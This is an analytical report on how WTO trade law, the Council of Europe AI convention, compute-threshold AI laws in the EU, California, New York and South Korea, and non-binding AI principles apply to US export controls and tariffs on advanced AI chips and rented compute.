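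*China – Raw Materials* (2011) is more helpful to the United States. The dispute concerned Chinese controls on exports of minerals such as bauxite and zinc. The panel accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that another WTO rule justifies, as long as the licensing adds no restriction of its own. China's system failed this test because officials could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents, which gave them undefined discretion to refuse a licence.

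The *Raw Materials* ruling is a weaker precedent than Jaffe's account suggests. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, declared the panel's licensing findings of no legal effect because the complaining governments had not set out that claim clearly enough. Another panel may still find the reasoning persuasive, but it lacks the authority of an adopted ruling.

Under these cases, American chip licences look like export restrictions. BIS can refuse an H100 shipment to Malaysia after a case-by-case review, and it can refuse shipments to Egypt even though it starts with a presumption of approval there. The *Raw Materials* reasoning might excuse a licence that only carries out a valid security measure, but a panel would first have to decide whether the measure is valid.

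The WTO's procedures support the broad meaning. In 2012 its members agreed to report "all quantitative restrictions" they apply, including non-automatic licensing, and to cite the WTO provision that justifies each one. The WTO's guide to Article XI lists the security exception among the possible justifications. A security control would need no justification if Article XI did not cover it.

### What China has asked the WTO to decide

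On 12 December 2022, two months after the first American controls on AI chips, China opened WTO dispute DS615 by requesting consultations with the United States. China's commerce ministry said the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to RTHK's *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs* (2022).

Besides Articles I and XI, China's complaint relies on several other provisions, listed by the US Trade Representative in USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*:

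- **Publication and administration.** Article X of the GATT requires members to publish trade rules promptly and administer them impartially. China says that BIS told certain chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the requirement.
- **Investment.** A separate agreement bans investment measures that conflict with Article XI. This claim would probably fail if the Article XI claim failed.
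- **Patents.** China argues that the controls stop patent owners from selling or licensing their patents.
- **Services.** China objects to limits on what American citizens and companies may do to support chipmaking in China.

China can challenge the American export controls without identifying a sale that BIS blocked, because WTO law presumes that a breach harms other members and lets them challenge a rule itself as well as individual decisions under it. China also complains about the scale of the American system. It counts about 2,800 items on the control list, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements, and says that a trader may need up to 29 steps to comply.

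The United States agreed to talks in January 2023 but denied that the WTO could decide the matter. It wrote that national security issues are political and "not susceptible to review" through dispute settlement. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks. The United States refused Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine among its reasons (Taipei Times, 2023). It accepted Taiwan, which had pointed to its large share of the world's semiconductor business.

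China revised its complaint in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and January 2025. In the last addition, which followed the American controls of December 2024, China cited the presumption of approval for other countries and the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent. Jaffe lists no later addition, so the complaint he describes does not cover the H200 policy of January 2026 or the remote-access rule of November 2026.

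USTR's page still lists the dispute as pending, and Jaffe notes that it has not gone to a panel. China could have asked for a panel as early as February 2023, 60 days after it requested consultations, under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements*.

### The wording of Article XXI(b)

If a panel found a breach, the United States would rely on Article XXI, the security exception. Paragraph (b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls into one of three categories. The first concerns nuclear materials and has little to do with chips. The other two concern military supply and emergencies.

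| Part of Article XXI(b) | Who decides? | What the panels have required |
|---|---|---|
| "essential security interests" | Mainly the member | An interest asserted in good faith |
| "which it considers necessary" | The member | A measure that could plausibly protect that interest |
| Military supply: traffic in arms, or in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" | The panel | No panel has applied it |
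| Emergency: action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | The panel | A situation serious enough to count as an emergency |

A separate paragraph covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. A member that blocks a server shipment because of a Security Council embargo can use that paragraph without proving that its own security is at risk.

The United States argues that "which it considers" applies to all of paragraph (b), and that a member therefore decides alone whether the exception covers its measure. This reading makes the three categories almost pointless. If the United States could decide for itself that any situation was an emergency, the drafters would have had no reason to list emergencies separately.

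### From Czechoslovakia to Russia

The oldest case closely resembles the chip dispute. In 1949, Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was granting export licences for some European destinations but not others. An American official had said the controls covered goods that could contribute to "military potential". Czechoslovakia replied that practically everything could do that, whereas Article XXI mentions only supplies for a military establishment.

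The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with only Czechoslovakia in favour. They did not examine whether the licences breached Article I. Cuba's delegate argued that they did not need to, because Article XXI overrode Article I.

The vote shows that governments accepted some discriminatory export licensing for security reasons from the start. But diplomats made the decision early in the Cold War and did not explain how far the exception went. The vote also counts against the American view that only the country making a security claim may review it, because the chairman asked members to decide whether the United States had justified its controls.

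No panel ruled on Article XXI until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). After the conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia restricted road and rail transport of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once a member invoked Article XXI. The United States, a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said the panel had no legal standard for judging a member's security interests.

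The panel rejected both positions. It held that it must decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and it defined an emergency broadly enough to include armed conflict, heightened tension and general instability in or around a state. The conflict with Ukraine qualified. Russia could then largely decide which interests to protect and how, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures could plausibly protect those interests. The transit restrictions met this standard, so Russia won.

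The panel also described essential security interests as those relating to a state's most basic functions, such as protecting its territory and people from external threats. It added that the further an emergency is from war, the more specifically a member must explain its security interests. A member that justified chip restrictions by a general wish to lead the world in AI would have difficulty on both points.

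### Later panels and the limits of plausibility

*Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020) showed that a measure can fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017, and a Saudi broadcaster was pirating a Qatari television network's programmes. The panel applied the identical security clause in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It accepted that there was an emergency and excused measures that kept the Qatari company from obtaining Saudi lawyers, because these were part of a policy of ending contact with Qatar. It did not excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, because it saw no plausible connection between tolerating piracy and protecting the country from terrorism.

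In December 2022, several panels ruled against the United States. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each challenged American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Hong Kong had challenged a rule that its goods must be labelled "China". The United States cited threats to its metal industries and the erosion of freedoms in Hong Kong. The panels held that neither situation was an emergency in international relations. The Hong Kong panel described an emergency as a "breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states", a stricter definition than the one in the Russian case.

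| Dispute | Was the measure excused? | Current legal force |
|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Yes | WTO members adopted the report |
| *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020) | In part | Not adopted after Saudi Arabia appealed |
| US steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | No | Not adopted after the United States appealed |
| US origin marking (2022) | No | Not adopted after the United States appealed |

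In all these reports, the panel itself decided whether the measure fell within the categories in paragraph (b), and a panel hearing a dispute over chips would probably do the same. However, even an adopted report does not formally bind later panels. The United States has never accepted this method, so losing such a dispute would be unlikely to surprise it or change its position.

### AI chips under the emergency limb

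The United States would probably find the emergency requirement the harder one to meet. Relations with China are tense, but the two governments have a truce on tariffs and minerals, their presidents met in November 2026, and BIS is willing to consider sales of H200s. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, by contrast, had stopped almost all contact with each other.

The United States could rely on the broader definition from the Russian case and point to heightened military tension over Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would greatly strengthen this argument. Today, though, a panel that followed the 2022 rulings would probably find no emergency. If Malaysia complained, the United States would also have to explain why tension with China justified restrictions on Malaysian companies.

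### AI chips under the military-supply limb

The military-supply clause is more promising for the United States because it does not require an emergency. It covers trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war" and trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. A chip made to military specifications for a missile might be an implement of war, but an H100 is not a weapon, and chips sold to data centres would normally have to fall under the second category.

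*Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee 2026) argues that commercial and dual-use chips do not qualify for the security exception. This reading is too narrow, because the second part of Article XXI(b)(ii) expressly covers goods other than arms when they are traded to supply a military establishment, which can include food, boots and computers. If a Chinese dealer buys H100s to pass on to a military laboratory, the sale supplies a military establishment even though the same chips could run an online shop.

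The American position that no panel may review a claim under the security exception is too broad, for the reason given by the panel in the Russia case. A panel would still have to decide whether a restriction relates to traffic that supplies the military. Jaffe thinks a panel would likely decide this in favour of the United States, because Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls.

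Kentaro Ikeda, who studied this part of the security exception before the 2022 rulings, proposed a test that considers how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive it is, and whether the country imposing the control faces military tension. Controls on advanced AI chips do fairly well on all three factors. But the factors are Ikeda's proposal, and the treaty's own test is the purpose of the trade. Evidence that some chips reached the Chinese army does not prove that the whole trade is meant to supply it.

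The United States can answer that Article XXI only requires its measure to relate to military traffic, and that officials cannot identify the military buyers without screening the others. This is a good argument for requiring a licence, but a weaker one for refusing it after screening shows that the buyer is a harmless online shop. A presumption of denial is easier to defend if BIS can show that civilian buyers often pass their chips to the military.

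Some of the conditions on H200 sales would be even harder to defend. The ban on military end users fits this part of the exception well, but the rule that China may receive no more than half the computing power that American customers receive seems to protect an American lead in AI. China's main complaint is that the controls do exactly this. The United States would have to show how the cap limits supplies to the Chinese army when every permitted shipment has already passed a check on its end use.

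The word "indirectly" helps the United States defend its licence requirement for Malaysia. BIS imposed the requirement because it fears that chips will be diverted from Malaysia to China, and diversion to the Chinese military would be indirect supply. BIS would need evidence about Malaysia in particular, since a chip can pass through almost any country. It would also have to show that it exempts American companies in Malaysia because it can supervise them more easily, not to favour American business.

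The United States has a good chance of defending controls aimed at military buyers and a reasonable chance of defending a broad licensing system that screens for them. Its defence weakens as the purpose of the controls shifts from restricting military supply to protecting US commercial leadership.

### Rented compute as a service

When the Singapore company rents H100s in Malaysia to the Chinese company, no goods cross a border, so Article XI barely applies. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) fits better because it covers services supplied "from the territory of one Member into the territory of any other Member", which describes a Malaysian data centre serving a customer in China.

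BIS says that its remote-access rule controls chips rather than services, but this would not keep the rule outside GATS. The Appellate Body decided in 1997, in a dispute over European banana imports, that a single measure can affect trade in both goods and services. A panel would consider how the rule affects cloud companies as well as what BIS formally controls.

Finding a breach is harder. GATS has its own most-favoured-nation rule, which protects foreign services and their suppliers. Malaysia could not easily use it against section 744.24, because the section applies to data centres in every foreign country. China would also have difficulty using it, because its company is the customer in this rental and the rule does not protect customers as such.

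China would have a better claim if its company were itself a cloud provider, such as Alibaba. Suppose Alibaba rents the 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to sell AI services to Indonesian businesses. Section 744.24 makes it harder for Alibaba to obtain compute than for a Japanese competitor that rents the same chips, which is less favourable treatment of a Chinese supplier. The United States would object that Alibaba's Indonesian business has nothing to do with the American market, and no panel appears to have decided such a case.

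GATS probably does not support another possible complaint, that the rule favours data centres in the United States, which may still rent H100s to Chinese companies. GATS requires a member to treat foreign suppliers as favourably as its own only in the sectors listed in its schedule, and those commitments concern access to the member's own market. A Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese customer is not trying to enter the American market.

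Neither agreement clearly covers restrictions on existing rentals. If the chips are already in Malaysia, there is no export to which the GATT could apply, and GATS has no clear rule against one state interfering in services between two others. A restriction on a new shipment to the data centre is easier to challenge under Article XI, because BIS may refuse the export itself.

If a GATS claim did succeed, the United States could invoke a similar security exception. The exception covers restrictions on services supplied "for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment", so it would apply to a ban on renting chips to an army laboratory. A ban on renting them to a shop would raise the same difficulties as a ban on selling them to one.

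WTO members' long-standing agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions would not have helped either. It covered only duties, not licences, and governments never settled whether it applied to services such as rented computing. The agreement lapsed in March 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Lapse of Key Digital Trade Measure Undermines Economic Growth, Innovation*.

### The 25% tariff on chips

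The American tariff on advanced chips is easier to challenge than the licences. Article II of the GATT forbids each WTO member to charge more than the maximum tariff listed for a product in its schedule. Many members cut that maximum to zero for computers and chips under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996. A later expansion added newer types of chip, as WITA's *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (2022) notes. Participants must give the zero rate to all WTO members, even those that did not join the agreement.

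The tariff on the H200 and similar products uses customs codes for computers and their parts, which the original agreement covers. The maximum duty the United States may charge on these products is zero, so a 25% duty on an H200 from Taiwan exceeds the limit. Taiwan would be the natural complainant because TSMC makes the chips there.

A complaint would have to rely on the American schedule, because the 1996 Information Technology Agreement is not one of the treaties that WTO panels enforce. India tried to use this distinction when the EU, Japan and Taiwan challenged its tariffs on phones and other electronics, arguing that it had never agreed under that agreement to remove duties on newer products. In 2023, the panels held that the zero rates in India's schedule bound it regardless. China has since sought a panel on Indian tariffs on technology goods, according to EIN Presswire's *Members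 consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures*.

The United States would again need the security exception. It imposed the chip tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It used the same section for the steel and aluminium tariffs that a WTO panel ruled against in 2022. The exception's military-supply provision would be no easier to satisfy, since it is hard to see how a 25% tariff on a Taiwanese chip keeps it from the Chinese army when BIS will then license its sale to China.

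Babic and Wong (2026) report that President Trump announced the tariff as a 25% fee on H200 sales to China. Article XI allows export taxes, but the US Constitution forbids them. By using a tariff instead, Washington chose a form that is easier to defend in an American court but harder to defend at the WTO. Even an export tax would have breached Article I if it applied only to chips bound for China, because the equal-treatment rule also covers charges on exports.

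### Appeals that nobody can hear

A WTO member that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which needs three of its seven seats filled to hear a case. It has been unable to take new appeals since December 2019, and all seven seats are now vacant because the United States blocks appointments. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* reports that American officials argue the body exceeded its powers, for example by treating its earlier decisions as binding precedent. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time in September 2026. A group of 130 members supports restarting the selection process.

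Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can stop a case indefinitely by appealing to the vacant Appellate Body. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on tax credits that China had challenged, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. It would presumably do the same with a ruling on chips.

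Some WTO members, including China, the EU, Japan and Singapore, have agreed to use arbitration as a substitute for the Appellate Body, but the United States has not. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that WTO arbitration requires both sides to agree, so China could not force the United States to take part.

Even an adopted ruling has limited effects. The WTO asks the losing member to change its measure, but it cannot strike down an American regulation or order BIS to issue a licence, and it does not award damages for past losses. In April 2026, the United States had still not fully carried out a ruling about Japanese steel that WTO members adopted in 2001, and it was still filing reports on it. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) lists the latest report as number 269.

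If the loser neither complies nor agrees on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits of equivalent value. China could then raise tariffs on American goods, but it already has stronger means of retaliation outside the WTO. Its ban on mineral exports helped bring about a truce within a year, while its WTO complaint has produced no ruling in four years.

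China may also have legal reasons for not taking its complaint past consultations. It lost the cases on raw materials and rare earths, and it now restricts mineral exports on security grounds. A ruling that limited the security exception to direct military supplies would make its own ban on gallium exports harder to defend. This is a guess, since China has not given it as a reason.

Smaller members have less to gain from retaliation. Antigua and Barbuda won a GATS case in 2005 over American restrictions on online gambling, and arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The two governments have still not settled the dispute. For Malaysia, higher tariffs on American technology would raise the cost of the data centres it wants to attract. A complaint might also affect licence applications for exports to Malaysia, since BIS considers how well the destination government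 cooperates.

Brazil has shown that a country on the new chip list can still use the WTO. On 24 November 2026, five days after the licence requirement took effect, WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel on extra American tariffs on its goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The request did not mention chips.

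## The Council of Europe AI treaty and laws triggered by the size of a training run

WTO rules apply to trade in chips and computing services, whatever the buyer does with them, while AI laws regulate the systems that developers build. These laws include a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, and laws with a training compute threshold, which impose duties on a developer once it has used a certain number of calculations to train a model. None of these laws caps the amount of compute that anyone may hold or use.

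### What the Framework Convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention requires each party to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life cycle are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and on identifying and reducing risks. It must also ensure that people affected by a system have enough information to contest its decisions, and a way to complain.

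Most of these duties let each government choose its method. Article 16 comes closest to a limit, because it requires parties to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. A government that judged live facial recognition incompatible with human rights would have to consider a ban but could choose a milder measure. The convention never mentions chips or computing power.

Most training runs are outside the convention. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could train a model on 100,000 H100s without any party to the convention having to apply it to the training.

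Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years. The conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

### Companies, security services and armies

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its choice later. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its own AI Act.

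*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argues that the unclear duty on private companies makes the law less predictable. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) goes further and describes most private-sector activity as exempt. That overstates the point, since a party that did nothing about private companies would breach the convention, though it would be hard to show a breach if the party had done even a little.

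A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Once in force for Norway, the convention would cover a Norwegian tax office's use of 1,000 rented H100s to choose which returns to audit. Norway would not have to apply it to an intelligence service's use of the same chips to find spies, and it would not cover an army's use of them to plan air defence.

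Opinio Juris calls the national security exclusion a blanket exemption. The condition about international law narrows it slightly, but mostly repeats duties that states already have. Governments that restrict AI chips usually cite national security, so they would probably rely on this exclusion if anyone challenged those controls under the convention.

### One ratification in two years

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. No others had been reported by early December.

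The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from members. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four states had ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027, because there is a waiting period of at least three months.

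Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new national laws, and governments may be wary of a Conference of the Parties that would develop shared expectations about how to apply the text. The article cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting a binding treaty before its institutions start work. Signatories must already avoid defeating the convention's purpose, but that purpose is so broad that the duty is weak.

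Malaysia and China cannot currently join the convention. Until it enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped negotiate it may sign. After that, the existing parties must agree unanimously to invite any other state.

### The EU's presumption above 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act is already in force and is much more specific. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, summarised on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers).

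The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that developers can learn this before training ends, because they have to reserve compute in advance and can forecast the total. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that the notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

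A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Showing only that the developer had few customers would not be enough.

If the presumption stands, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. It does not need a licence to train the model, and the Act sets no upper limit on the size of the run.

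These duties apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, regardless of where the developer or the chips are. If the Chinese company in the running example trained a model in Malaysia with more than 10^25 operations and sold access to it in France, it would have to notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU. The Singapore company that owns the chips would have no such duties, because it only rented them out. The EU bases its legal authority on sales in its own territory, which is much less controversial than the American claim over chips made with American technology.

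The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

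The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that disagrees with how the Commission counts operations could therefore ask the Court to overturn a fine.

### California, New York and South Korea

California, New York and South Korea have set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, leaves the number to a presidential decree.

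| Law | Training operations | Additional test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None, but the developer can contest the presumption | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the full duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
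| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Advanced technology and a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

California counts computing power used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning toward its threshold. It also covers a developer that has started training and intends to pass the threshold. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, whereas New York allows 72 hours.

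South Korea requires the developer to identify and reduce risks, set up a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Its law also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. But the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The same training run can therefore lead to different legal duties in each place. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have the full set of duties in the EU if it sold the model there. In California it would have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model. South Korea would consider the model's technology and risks as well as its training compute before imposing any duties.

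### Why similar laws do not make an international norm

Training compute thresholds are not yet customary law. Only a few governments have adopted them, and those governments disagree about where to set the threshold and what legal consequences should follow from crossing it. Two of the laws come from American states rather than the federal government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services contain no training compute threshold.

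The governments that have adopted thresholds present them as their own policy choices. New York may have copied California's threshold to make compliance easier for companies, but that would not show that either state felt bound by international law.

The laws can still influence developers elsewhere. A company that sells one model worldwide may find it easier to test that model to the EU's standard than to prepare a separate version for Europe. But this depends on the company's commercial interests, and a developer that stays out of the EU market can ignore the standard.

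If the Framework Convention enters into force, the AI Act will become part of how the EU implements it. Norway and Japan would not have to adopt the EU's compute threshold, since each party chooses its own measures. No treaty sets a common threshold, though one could. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 to call for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, covering technologies with global security implications. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* does not report any proposed limit on compute.

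### How long 750 chips take to reach the threshold

Suppose the Chinese company rents 750 H100s in Malaysia to train a model. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips rarely reach that speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so assume that they average 40% of it. A day has 86,400 seconds:

750 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day

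At this rate, the company would need about 390 days to reach 10^25 operations and nearly 11 years to reach 10^26. These figures depend on the assumed efficiency, which is one reason the Commission asks for the method as well as the estimate. At 35% of peak speed, for example, reaching 10^25 would take about 445 days.

The American rule on foreign data centres counts hardware capacity instead, so the 750 H100s stay just under its threshold of 12 million TPP on the first day and on the 390th. Under the same assumptions, four rentals by the Chinese company would have these results:

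| H100s | Rental period | Capacity (TPP) | Training operations | Above the US threshold? | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90 days | 7.9 million | 1.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 750 | 400 days | 11.9 million | 1.03 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 15.8 million | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 60 days | 158 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

If the company moved its half-trained model to another data centre, the EU's count would continue because it is tied to the model. The American count would start again with the new site's chips, unless the two sites worked as one.

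The two measures also treat precision differently. An H100's TPP is the same at 8 bits as at 16, but the AI Act counts each floating-point operation once, whatever its bit length. If the company trained the model entirely in 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, it would reach 10^25 operations in about 195 days at the same efficiency, but the American figure would not change.

### Whether training compute measures risk

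The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out. Better algorithms and data let developers achieve the same performance with fewer operations, so the models that a fixed threshold misses become more capable over time. As hardware gets cheaper, the threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. At the efficiency assumed above, 10,000 H100s reach the EU threshold in about a month.

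The objection is most serious for models that do much of their computation after training. A reasoning model works through a long series of steps before it answers, and it often performs better with more time. The extra steps use more compute each time someone runs the model but add nothing to the training total.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an early example. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters (weights) to process each token (piece of text), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 with relatively little extra training, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

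In a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also in 2024, defended thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training a model, while regulators can test its capabilities only afterwards, and a high threshold spares most small developers from paperwork. Hooker is right that a threshold is a poor final test of danger, but Heim and Koessler have the better case on how to use one, provided that regulators can also regulate dangerous models below it and exempt harmless ones above it.

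The EU's law comes closest to this. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the model's size, training data, compute, abilities and number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a reasoning model such as R1 if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

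The Commission can also amend the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament and the Council, although either can object. The Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, describe 10^25 as an initial threshold that is expected to change as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise treats systemic risk as a category whose boundary shifts as the most advanced models improve. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

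California's law gives no one a comparable power to designate a model below 10^26 operations. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York also put its threshold in the statute, so changing it requires another law. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree, and the additional tests let it exclude a large model that poses little risk. Those tests cannot extend the law to a dangerous model below the threshold, because a developer has to meet the compute test as well as the others.

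## Non-binding principles and political commitments on AI

Most international texts on AI create no legal duties. Governments have adopted principles at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, and at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Companies have made promises at AI summits. Far more states have accepted non-binding texts than have ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, partly because accepting them requires little of a state.

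### How soft law affects conduct

Soft law can still affect how a company behaves, usually because a customer, a legislature or a court decides to use it.

The simplest method is public reporting. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD later set up a reporting framework for it. Since April 2025 the OECD has published answers from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI about how they find and reduce risks, but it does not verify them. However, a company that describes safeguards it doesn't have may mislead its customers, which consumer law in many countries forbids.

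Peer pressure seems to have partly worked after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the final days, which suggests the deadline mattered. Several other signatories missed the deadline and suffered no obvious consequence.

Buyers can make a voluntary standard a condition of doing business. Nvidia, for example, expects its suppliers to follow the Responsible Business Alliance's industry code, which draws on UN and labour standards. A supplier that ignores the code risks losing Nvidia's orders.

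Legislatures sometimes turn soft law into binding law. The OECD published voluntary guidance on minerals from conflict areas in 2011, and since 2021 an EU regulation has required large importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold to carry out checks based on it. Chipmakers use some of these metals. California similarly required large AI developers to publish risk plans much like those the companies had promised in Seoul.

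Courts can also use soft law as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In 2021 a Dutch court relied partly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights when it ordered Shell to cut its net carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024, but it also consulted international standards when assessing Shell's duty of care. A claimant could use the same method against a chip company, but only if a standard contained specific provisions on chips.

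### What the texts say about compute

The main AI texts have little to say about chips. Where they touch on compute, they mostly encourage wider access to it or ask people to use AI safely:

| Text | On access | On safe use |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Governments should foster access to computing infrastructure | AI systems should be robust, secure and safe |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | States should contribute infrastructure, funding and expertise to AI for development | No social scoring or mass surveillance; preference for energy-efficient methods |
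| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Nothing specific on compute | Developers should test their models and secure them, including the servers |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Nothing | Developers should not build or release a model if they cannot keep its risks below their own limits |
| UN General Assembly resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 (2024) | Help for developing countries; a non-discriminatory business environment | States should not use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
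| Global Digital Compact (2024) | More high-performance computing capacity in developing countries | Transparency, accountability and human oversight |
| New Delhi summit declaration (2026) | A voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI |

None of these texts limits the supply of chips or calls for sellers to refuse customers. The Seoul commitments come closest, but the refusal they call for concerns a developer's own models. Nvidia, which joined the commitments after the summit, could keep its promise by holding back a dangerous model of its own while selling any number of H100s to other developers.

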